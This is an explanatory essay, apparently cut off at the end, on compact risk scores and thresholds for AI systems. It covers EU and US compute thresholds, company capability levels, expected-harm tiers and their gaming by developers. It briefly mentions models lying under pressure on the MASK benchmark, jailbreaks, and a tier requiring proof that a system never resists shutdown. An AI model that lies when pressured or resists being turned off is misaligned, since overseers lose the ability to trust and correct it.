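# Compact Risk Scores for AI Systems and the Gaming of Fixed Thresholds

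## What a compact risk score is and why people want one

A compact risk score for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a number, grade or category that indicates how dangerous the system is, based on a few measured properties. Governments use such scores to decide which systems fall under stricter rules, and companies use them to decide when a new model needs stronger safeguards before release. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Several developers test their models for dangerous abilities and sort the results into levels, each with its own safeguards. Scores may use one measurement or a dozen, but all of them have a threshold that determines how a system is treated.

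### The terms, with a self-driving taxi

Suppose a self-driving taxi's software sometimes fails to detect pedestrians in dark clothing at night. That tendency is a hazard, which is a property or behaviour of an AI system that could cause harm. Risk is the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, given how people use the system and what protects them from it. The taxi has the same hazard on a closed track as outside a row of pubs at midnight, but the risk is much higher near the pubs. A human safety driver would lower the risk without changing the hazard.

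Suppose a city has to decide which self-driving taxis may drive after dark. Nobody can observe the risk directly, so the city counts how often the safety driver has to take over per thousand kilometres. That count is a measured input, and because it stands in for the risk, it is also a proxy. The city might add a second input, such as the share of test dummies that the car detects in the dark, and combine the two by a stated rule into one number, a composite score. If the city treats all taxis scoring between 0 and 30 alike, and all taxis scoring between 31 and 60 alike, those ranges are bands, and the value at which one band ends and the next begins is a threshold. A threshold becomes a trigger when crossing it sets off a required response, such as a ban on night driving.

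A company could also tell its safety drivers to wait a little longer before they grab the wheel, which would improve the count without making the car safer. Gaming means changing a measured input to reach a better band without a matching change in the hazard.

### Five steps from system to response

Statisticians have built composite scores for decades to rank countries on innovation or sustainability. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the standard guide in 2008. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* acknowledges that the work owes more to "the craftsmanship of the modeller than to universally accepted scientific rules". Building a composite score for an AI system takes five steps, each of which can introduce a different error.

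1. Choose the inputs. Candidates include training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP), results on tests of dangerous skills, and the developer's revenue or spending. The designers may pick what is easy to measure and leave out what matters most.

2. Measure them. A developer adds up the operations, or an evaluator runs the tests. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, point out that a capability test gives only a lower bound, since a model may have abilities that the evaluators failed to draw out.

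3. Combine them. The designers may add the inputs, multiply them, weight them or take the worst. *CORTEX* (2025), a scheme for scoring groups of AI vulnerabilities, starts from a likelihood rating times an impact rating, adjusts for context such as public exposure and the maturity of governance, and ends with a number between 0 and 1. In its worked example, two groups with raw products of 2 and 3 finish at 0.512 and 0.543, so a gap of one half has shrunk to about 6 percent. The choice of formula and weights is a matter of judgement, and a good result on one input can cover up a failure on another.

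4. Cut the result into bands. Two systems that differ by less than the measurement error can land in different bands, while two that differ a great deal share one.

5. Attach a response. This may be a report to a regulator, further testing, tighter security or a decision not to release. The response may fit the score and miss the danger, because nobody has traced how a system in that band would come to hurt anyone.

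Errors at one step carry into later ones, so a carefully placed threshold at step 4 cannot recover a factor that the designers dropped at step 1. The score's weaknesses are also hard to see from the final number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that numerical scores are easy to compare and add up but can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

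### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

How closely a threshold tracks actual harm depends on what its designers chose to measure. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) treat training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, and capabilities as a proxy for risk. Quantities closer to risk are more relevant but harder to measure, so the paper gives each kind of threshold a separate role.

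A compute threshold is a set amount of training compute. Developers can easily calculate a model's training compute and can forecast it before training begins. Training compute is somewhat related to danger because much of the recent growth in capabilities came from larger training runs. But it indicates harm only indirectly, through capabilities, and many models with high training compute may be harmless. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use the threshold as an initial filter to pick out models for scrutiny, oversight and some precautionary security, but not to decide whether a developer may release a model.

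A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. These abilities are closely linked to harm, since a model that helps chemists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins. But the threshold doesn't account for how many malicious actors exist, how skilled and willing they are, or how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues still make it the main trigger for extra safeguards because evaluators can test abilities much more reliably than anyone can estimate risk.

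A risk threshold is an explicit limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have long used such limits. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI threshold might limit how many percentage points a system may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage.

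Limits of this kind can be added together. The American space industry once had a separate threshold of 30 × 10⁻⁶ for each of three launch dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with a single combined threshold of 1 × 10⁻⁴, which is roughly their sum. This works because the three dangers share a unit. Test scores in virology and hacking have no common unit, so a company that sets capability thresholds without estimating risk may tolerate far more danger in one field than in the other.

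The main reason not to simply use risk thresholds is that the risk estimates are poor. There are few past AI incidents to count, so estimators rely on models and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on malicious actors. Fixing a limit in advance prevents a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and the process is subjective enough to allow this.

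Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold. A company or regulator first sets the risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which maps the pathways from an AI system's abilities to harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, which is the main basis for day-to-day decisions. The risk threshold informs those decisions but doesn't determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

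By June 2024, three companies had published policies with capability thresholds. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, though the frameworks' effectiveness remains uncertain. Companies have been slower to set the risk thresholds that were supposed to underlie these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework 16 percent for setting a risk tolerance. The framework defines severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars), but it does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition. This suggests that a company can set capability thresholds without stating how much risk they are meant to allow.

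### Tiers defined by expected harm

In a June 2025 memo, Caputo and colleagues propose "risk tiers", bands whose boundaries are defined as an X percent chance of Y harm, with Y measured in lives lost, economic damage or some other way. In their example, an 85 percent chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1 percent chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95 percent chance of the first and a 5 percent chance of the second might both be unacceptable. The memo came out of a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society.

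To place a system in such a tier, an assessor needs a lot of information that a proxy score does not require. The assessor has to trace a causal path from the model's features, through hazards and hazardous situations, to people getting hurt. This involves modelling where the system will run and what malicious actors can do. The assessor must also estimate how likely those actors are to steal the model or get past its safeguards, and what they would do next. Caputo and colleagues doubt that companies can collect all of this alone, and expect government bodies to supply much of the information about threats.

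The tier can then change while the model stays the same. If someone discovers a new jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse), or a skilled new group of attackers appears, the expected harm rises and the system may move up a tier, even though its training compute is unchanged. The memo therefore has developers sort a system before training (using forecasts), at checkpoints during training, once safeguards are in place, and after release whenever the threats or the model's abilities change substantially. Each tier would also have a safety buffer to keep borderline cases from slipping into a lower tier, and the buffer would be wider where measurement is worse or the stakes are higher.

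This scheme also counts safeguards. Caputo and colleagues imagine a "risk budget" in which a developer measures each safeguard in the same units as the risk and picks whichever combination brings the system down to an acceptable tier. Their deliberately arbitrary example is a refusal technique that cuts successful misuse by 10 percent at a cost of $500,000. Under a pure compute threshold, spending that money on the technique would not change the score.

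Cybersecurity looks like the best candidate for numerical risk estimates today, because the field has established methods and incident reporting, and because minor AI-enabled attacks will probably come before major ones and give assessors something to learn from. Loss of control over an AI system and damage to fundamental rights are much harder to quantify. When a risk can't be quantified, the memo uses tiers based on representative scenarios, and when scenarios don't work either, it uses tiers based on capabilities. So for some of the gravest dangers, the proposal may end up close to the proxies it was meant to improve on.

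*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method used in nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors estimate likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A software workbook then turns the results into a report card with aggregated risk levels. The report card is about as compact as any other score, but a reader who doubts it can trace the reasoning behind it.

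A single number for expected harm doesn't show how likely or how severe the harm is. A 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 10 chance of 100 deaths both come to ten expected deaths, but a society may reasonably fear one more than the other. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators who limit fatalities commonly set several pairs of likelihood and severity instead of a single value.

### The case for few numbers, and what they leave out

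Compact risk scores are useful partly because they are fast, even when a fuller assessment is possible in principle. A regulator can apply a compute threshold before a model exists, whereas a risk model takes expert work, I would guess months of it, and may still have enormous error bars. Ziosi and colleagues describe classification schemes as heuristics that let an organisation focus quickly on the uses and dangers that matter for a given type of system. A published threshold is also predictable, so a developer can tell from its own plans which duties it will face and budget for them.

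Comparison matters because the public bears the risk from all developers at once. Caputo and colleagues complain that each company has its own approach, so nobody can easily see the total risk or how much each system adds to it. A common scale would help, provided everyone measures the same way.

Probably the most influential argument for compact scores in AI policy is that they help companies commit in advance. Under company frameworks, if a model reaches a stated ability, the company must put stated safeguards in place. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models has a similar structure. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers choose their own acceptable level of risk under the Code but must define measurable tiers beforehand, so that they cannot loosen their tolerance as a release date approaches. A long qualitative assessment is much easier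 to reinterpret under pressure than a number.

People who build country rankings have long had a similar argument about whether to combine indicators into a single score. Supporters say that a single score captures something real and gets policymakers' attention. Opponents prefer to stop at a well-chosen set of separate indicators because they consider the weights arbitrary. The European Commission handbook doesn't settle the dispute and treats a composite score mainly as a way to start a discussion. A score used as a trigger needs to be more reliable, because a model's risk band then largely decides what its developer must do, and an error does more harm than a misleading headline.

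The basic worry about compact scores is that risk depends on things outside the model. A company might run a model on its own servers, with filters on dangerous requests and staff who watch for misuse. If anyone could instead download the same model and remove the filters, the risk would be different, even though the training compute and underlying abilities would be the same. The people affected also differ between deployments. For self-driving vehicles, Ziosi and colleagues cite an engineering standard that lists stakeholders ranging from passengers and pedestrians to taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. A count of how often safety drivers take over covers very few of these groups' concerns.

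These omissions can make a score too strict as well as too lax. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies tend to ask whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm but neglect how likely that harm is, which can make thresholds too restrictive where attackers lack access to the model or society has strengthened its defences. A developer whose model exceeds such a threshold may have a legitimate complaint. It also has a motive to lower its score in whatever way is easiest, and Ziosi and colleagues list the gaming of thresholds and definitions among the known weaknesses of classification schemes.

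## Triggers that rest on a single measurement

The simplest risk score has one measured input and one threshold, so nobody has to choose how to weight and combine inputs. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute as that input, while developers have mostly used tests of dangerous abilities. People still disagree about how to measure each and what should happen when a model crosses the threshold.

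### How to count training compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each training token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. This gives the approximation that the European Commission (2025) includes in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models:

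C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a little under two thirds of the EU threshold of 10²⁵. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens ends up on the other side:

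6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure for Meta's Llama 3 405B, according to the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so putting their total parameter count into the formula would overstate their compute.

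A developer can also estimate the number of operations from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10,000 of these chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in a little over three weeks.

The Commission accepts any estimation method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. The two models discussed earlier are far enough from the threshold that an error of this size would not move either across it.

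Deciding which operations count is harder. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 training examples with an AI system, keeps the best 10 and doesn't publish them, it has to count the compute for all 100. It can leave out the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from. Training on a parent model's outputs is therefore one of several ways to stay under a compute threshold.

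*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) proposes counting only the compute used in pre-training, the large run that gives a model its general abilities. This was partly for a practical reason: developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to keep measuring it. Heim and Koessler also found that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training, so excluding it would now leave out more than it did in 2024.

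### What happens above the EU threshold

The AI Act reserves its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the EU presumes a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The model then counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

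Under *Article 52*, the developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold, which can happen before the model exists. The Commission expects developers to estimate the compute before a large training run begins, since they have to plan and reserve it in advance. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold still has to monitor its compute during training and afterwards.

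When it notifies the Commission, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission's guidelines focus on evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. This route therefore seems to offer little to a developer whose model is very capable but well protected. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the classification stands.

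A model below the 10²⁵ threshold isn't necessarily exempt. The Commission can designate it as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. This lets the Commission act against a dangerous model that took little compute to train, but someone has to notice the model first, whereas above the threshold compute alone triggers the duties. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

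The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its page on enforcement powers lists fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and it can also demand access to a model or have a developer withdraw it from the market. On 29 August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security and external evaluation, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A request is an early step in an investigation and doesn't imply that the company broke the law.

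The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law, and several governments want it to. In July 2025, the news service MLex reported that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a revision (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

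### Compute and revenue in California and New York

The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies developing a model above that threshold had to notify the government, describe how they were protecting the model from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators continued to use the same threshold.

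California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines the compute threshold with a revenue threshold. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

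The stricter duties apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and the compute conditions. A company with $400 million in revenue has only the basic duties, even if its model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A company with $10 billion in revenue has no frontier duties if its largest model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The revenue condition limits the heavier paperwork to companies that can afford it, but because it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, it also lets a small company with a dangerous model do less.

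New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 set a threshold of $100 million in compute spending by a developer. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Both states also define the harm they want to prevent in similar terms, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) summarises as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither state derived its compute threshold from that definition, so 10²⁶ operations does not correspond to any particular estimated chance of such a disaster.

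### The argument over compute as a proxy

Heim and Koessler make the most detailed practical case for compute thresholds. They point out that compute can be forecast early, which makes it useful as a first filter, and that cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. A developer that cuts its training compute while using the same methods will also get a less capable model, but it might lower its score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable.

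Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that chips for a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million. A high threshold therefore spares most universities and start-ups. This protection weakens over time, because the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. Falling compute prices don't weaken California's revenue condition in the same way.

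Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from late 2024, argues that regulating models by their actual dangers, as critics of compute thresholds want, would require expensive tests to identify those dangers. Without a cheap filter, every new model would need these tests, and start-ups would suffer most. The essay instead proposes testing every model above a compute threshold and restricting only those that do badly. If the first generation of models above the threshold proves harmless, the government can raise it.

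The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of Cohere, a language model developer with a stake in how governments regulate such models. In a 2024 paper she questioned whether training compute tracks risk and warned that thresholds could soon be obsolete. Small models have repeatedly overtaken larger, older ones as training methods and data improved. The same number of training operations therefore produces a more capable model each year, and a threshold that once separated the most capable models from the rest stops doing so.

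Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They add a step to the chain from compute to abilities to risk by placing the model's prediction error between compute and abilities. Each link in the chain is imperfect, and the errors accumulate. If, for illustration, each correlation were 0.8 and the errors at each link were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and differences in compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

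Improvements made after pre-training further weaken the link between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. On those figures, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations could, after improvement, perform like an unimproved model trained with 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵, while its training compute stayed well below the EU threshold. Larger models can benefit from the same techniques, so compute may still show roughly which of two models is more capable, but it is much less useful for showing whether either can do something dangerous.

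By the time *Transformer* published its essay, this problem had already arisen with OpenAI's o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning for longer before it responds. The essay suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even the compute a model uses while answering. It also points to drafts of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Some drafts covered any model with abilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. That would catch efficient models below the threshold, but a developer would have to test a model to learn whether the law applied to it, and the threshold was supposed to avoid that expensive testing.

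The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Heim and Koessler don't want compute to determine which safeguards a model needs, and they expect regulators to add other measurements over time. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which experts wrote for the state's governor in 2025, also advised combining compute with other metrics. The two sides disagree mainly about how much harm will come from models below the threshold. A compute threshold will catch a new dangerous ability in time if the first model to have it is nearly always one of the largest. But it will miss most of the dangerous models if the main danger comes later, when many groups can reproduce that ability cheaply.

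That disagreement also explains why there is no agreement on whether to raise or lower the threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, since smaller runs produce the same abilities. Evidence that models just above it are harmless is a reason to raise it, and so is the growing number of companies that cross it. Heim and Koessler add that society's defences and the number of capable attackers matter, and these can change in either direction. The French and German position is based on the burden on companies, so it is not evidence that models at 10²⁵ are safe.

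### How many models the thresholds will cover

A filter is useful only if it leaves regulators with a manageable number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and two exceeded 10²⁶. The paper also forecasts how these numbers will grow by the end of 2028.

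| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecast starts from the total compute companies will use for AI. Kumar and Manning took estimates of its annual growth from two sources, 3.4 times and 6.3 times, and gave the lower one three times as much weight, which produces about 4.1. They assumed that 40 percent of this compute would go into training models for public release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the following two years. They then divided that training compute among large and small models in the proportions they had observed from 2017 to 2023.

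One of the most uncertain assumptions is how much of a year's training compute the largest model takes. The share was 46 percent in 2020, the year of OpenAI's GPT-3, but only 15 percent in 2022. At most two runs of the largest size can happen in a year if each takes half of the total, but as many as 20 can if each takes 5 percent. Kumar and Manning let the share vary between 5 and 50 percent, which helps explain why their intervals are so wide.

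The counts don't translate directly into legal duties. Some of the models will never be on sale in Europe, and others may be image or video generators that fall outside the rules. But the dataset includes only notable models, and the forecast leaves out companies that modify someone else's model and may take on duties of their own.

News from the EU suggests that growth has been at least as fast as forecast. To rise from about 30 to 165 by the end of 2028, the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP would have to grow by an average of about 37 a year, with fewer in the early years. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. The comparison is loose because both figures are forecasts. Once the Commission publishes the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires, anyone can check the forecast for Europe against the models the law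 actually covers.

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. Covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would keep the regulator's workload fairly steady. But a model that was as dangerous as before could drop out of scope because a competitor had trained a bigger one.

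### From a test result to a capability level

Most developers with safety frameworks rely on tests of dangerous abilities rather than on compute. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. These thresholds are usually written descriptions, but a test produces a number, so somebody has to decide whether the result fits the description.

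The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyberattacks. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model also during development.

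No single test shows whether a model "removes existing bottlenecks". Evaluators usually begin with cheap automated tasks, such as written questions or hacking exercises. If a model does badly even with good tools and several attempts, the developer can be fairly confident that the model is below the threshold. A good result is harder to interpret, because solving exercises is easier than attacking a real company. The evaluators then run more realistic and expensive tests, and in the end the developer's staff have to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold.

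Even an expensive test may be inconclusive. In a hypothetical trial, 40 people without specialist training plan a difficult laboratory procedure, half of them with help from a model. Eight of the 20 with the model succeed, compared with four of the 20 without it. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but with so few people, a standard 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points worse to 48 points better. The company can't show from this result either that the model is dangerous or that it is safe.

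When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections, known as ASL-3, without having established that the model required them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required these protections for a model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 could do this. The protections included tighter security against theft of the model and filters aimed at weapons-related requests. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

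This caution is justified because a capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. If companies waited for proof, poor testing would keep a model in the lower band. When they act on what they can't rule out, poor testing leads to stronger safeguards, which gives developers a reason to improve their tests. But the band then reflects the evaluators' uncertainty as well as the model's abilities, so two models may have the same safeguards even though one clearly has the dangerous ability and the other is just hard to test.

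A developer can avoid most of this judgement by choosing one benchmark and one number. xAI did so in its August 2025 risk management framework, under which a model was acceptable for deployment if it was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. The benchmark first uses neutral questions to establish what a model appears to believe. It then pressures the model to say something else and checks whether the new answer contradicts the earlier one.

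This trigger is about as plain as a trigger can be. Outsiders can run the test, and a manager can't easily reinterpret the result just before a release. But a model that lied in 49 out of 100 cases would pass. xAI used the criterion to address the risk of losing control of an AI system, and a model could cause that kind of harm without telling the kind of lies MASK measures. It might misunderstand an instruction, or openly pursue a harmful plan that nobody was monitoring. The criterion is much clearer than OpenAI's descriptions but much harder to connect to the harm it is supposed to prevent.

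### Putting company thresholds into a common unit

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to make these thresholds comparable. They began with the wording that the three main companies use for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", whereas OpenAI's refers to what a model can do. Google DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's High level appear to concern roughly the same harm, but a model could reach High without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold after February 2026. An earlier version had listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold to be set later, and the new version dropped the category.

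The paper's proposed common unit is expected harm per year. For each type of attack, the calculation is:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

An assessor estimates the expected harm with and without the AI system, and the difference is the harm that the system adds. Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 attacks of a certain kind each year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm rises to $450 million, so the model adds $250 million.

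The paper then multiplies the harm by an exposure factor, which depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model through the company's servers and lower if only vetted customers can use it. It can be higher if anybody can download and modify the model. With invented factors of 0.4 and 2, the model in the example would add $100 million in harm if released to vetted customers and $500 million if released for download. Because its abilities are the same in both cases, a capability threshold would put both releases in the same band, while a threshold of $300 million in added harm would separate them.

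The chance of success can itself depend on several steps. An attacker may have to get into a network, gain more privileges, move to other machines and steal the data, and a failure at any step ends the attack. The paper multiplies the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps worked. A five-step attack in which each step works 80 percent of the time succeeds about 33 percent of the time. Raising each step to 90 percent raises the attack's chance of success to about 59 percent. Separate hacking tests can therefore show only a modest improvement when the chance of completing a whole attack has risen a lot.

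The real numbers are hard to find. The paper estimates the yearly worldwide cost of cybercrime at $500 billion, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of that central estimate, but this is a floor because it excludes unreported losses. The paper relies on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network for evidence of what AI systems can do. This simulation shows whether a model can carry out a long operation, but not how often it would succeed against real defenders.

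Anterola and colleagues chose the remaining values themselves, including the success rates and exposure factors, and present them as illustrations. An auditor could see these assumptions and challenge them one at a time, which is difficult with a phrase like "severe scale". But a company and its auditor could reach very different totals from the same test results, and a regulator would need a way to resolve the disagreement before it could base penalties on the total.

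The paper did not propose a number for biological weapons because the evidence was too thin. This is a difficulty for capability thresholds, because Anthropic and OpenAI took some of their most prominent precautionary steps in biology. Both companies could decide that they were unable to rule out a dangerous ability, but a shared minimum standard in units of harm would require much better data on how often people try to make such weapons, where they fail and how much an AI system helps.

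The third danger is AI systems that automate AI research. Faster progress could make many other risks worse, so there is no single path to harm, and the paper uses the speed of progress instead of expected harm. An assessor chooses a measure of AI progress, works out its usual trend, and checks whether a new model breaks that trend. All three companies' thresholds refer to something like this acceleration, which makes agreement easier than it is for cyberattacks. However, a break in the trend becomes visible only after progress has sped up, and by then the developer may already be using the model to build its successor.

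## Scores that rate a whole system from a few properties

Training compute and a hacking test each capture only part of what makes a system dangerous, so several organisations have designed scores that combine multiple properties. The Future of Life Institute counts how many of three properties a system has, while the Canadian government adds up the answers to 65 questions. Only the Canadian score is mandatory, and only for software that federal departments use to make decisions about people.

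### Counting autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) bases its tiers on three properties. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale dangers from technology, considers systems that combine all three the most dangerous, because they could replace people instead of serving as their tools.

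- Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify, but OpenAI's language model GPT-4 does not.
- Generality is strong if the system can do a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not.
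- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is a general model. AlphaFold qualifies, as does OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but GPT-4 does not.

The number of strong properties a system has determines its tier, from 0 to 3. A system that meets the compute threshold goes in the top tier regardless of that number.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
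|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | No strong property | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | One strong property | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities, including red-teaming |
| RT2 | Two strong properties | Registration with the national authority | National authorities approve the company's assessment that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| RT3 | All three | The national authority approves a safety and security plan | National authorities certify a formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including controllability, cybersecurity, resistance to misuse and a permanent kill switch |
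| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP for training, or more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second when running | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The RT4 ban would last until countries agreed to lift it. AlphaFold and GPT-4 each have one strong property, so they belong in RT1, while o3 has two and belongs in RT2.

The institute compares the RT2 requirement to the rules for American nuclear plants, whose operators must submit a study putting the yearly risk of a meltdown below one in a million. RT3 goes further and requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. The proof must show, among other things, that the system will never resist being turned off. The institute describes neural networks as unverifiable, and hopes that AI systems will soon write programs that people can verify. Until then, RT3 amounts to a ban on deploying any neural network that is strong in all three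 properties.

The definitions include examples but no tests. A regulator would have to decide how many steps make a "many-step" task, which experts to compare the system with, and how much oversight is significant. If remote staff help each self-driving taxi once an hour, the company could argue that its taxis aren't autonomous. The proposal makes national authorities responsible for approving the safety evidence but doesn't specify who assigns systems to tiers.

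The count can also rise when a system becomes safer. A self-driving taxi that drives worse than a professional has autonomy as its only strong property, which puts it in RT1. If the software improves until it matches expert drivers, the taxi also has strong intelligence and moves to RT2, even though it will probably hit fewer pedestrians.

Systems with the same count may have little else in common. The institute lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games without knowing the rules in advance, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence. MuZero would share RT2 with o3, so its developer would have to register this game-playing program before training and estimate its risk of major harm. A system that fell just short of "strong" on all three properties would be in RT0, with no requirements, but a slight improvement on each could take it straight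 to RT3.

### A revised version, and the compute limits

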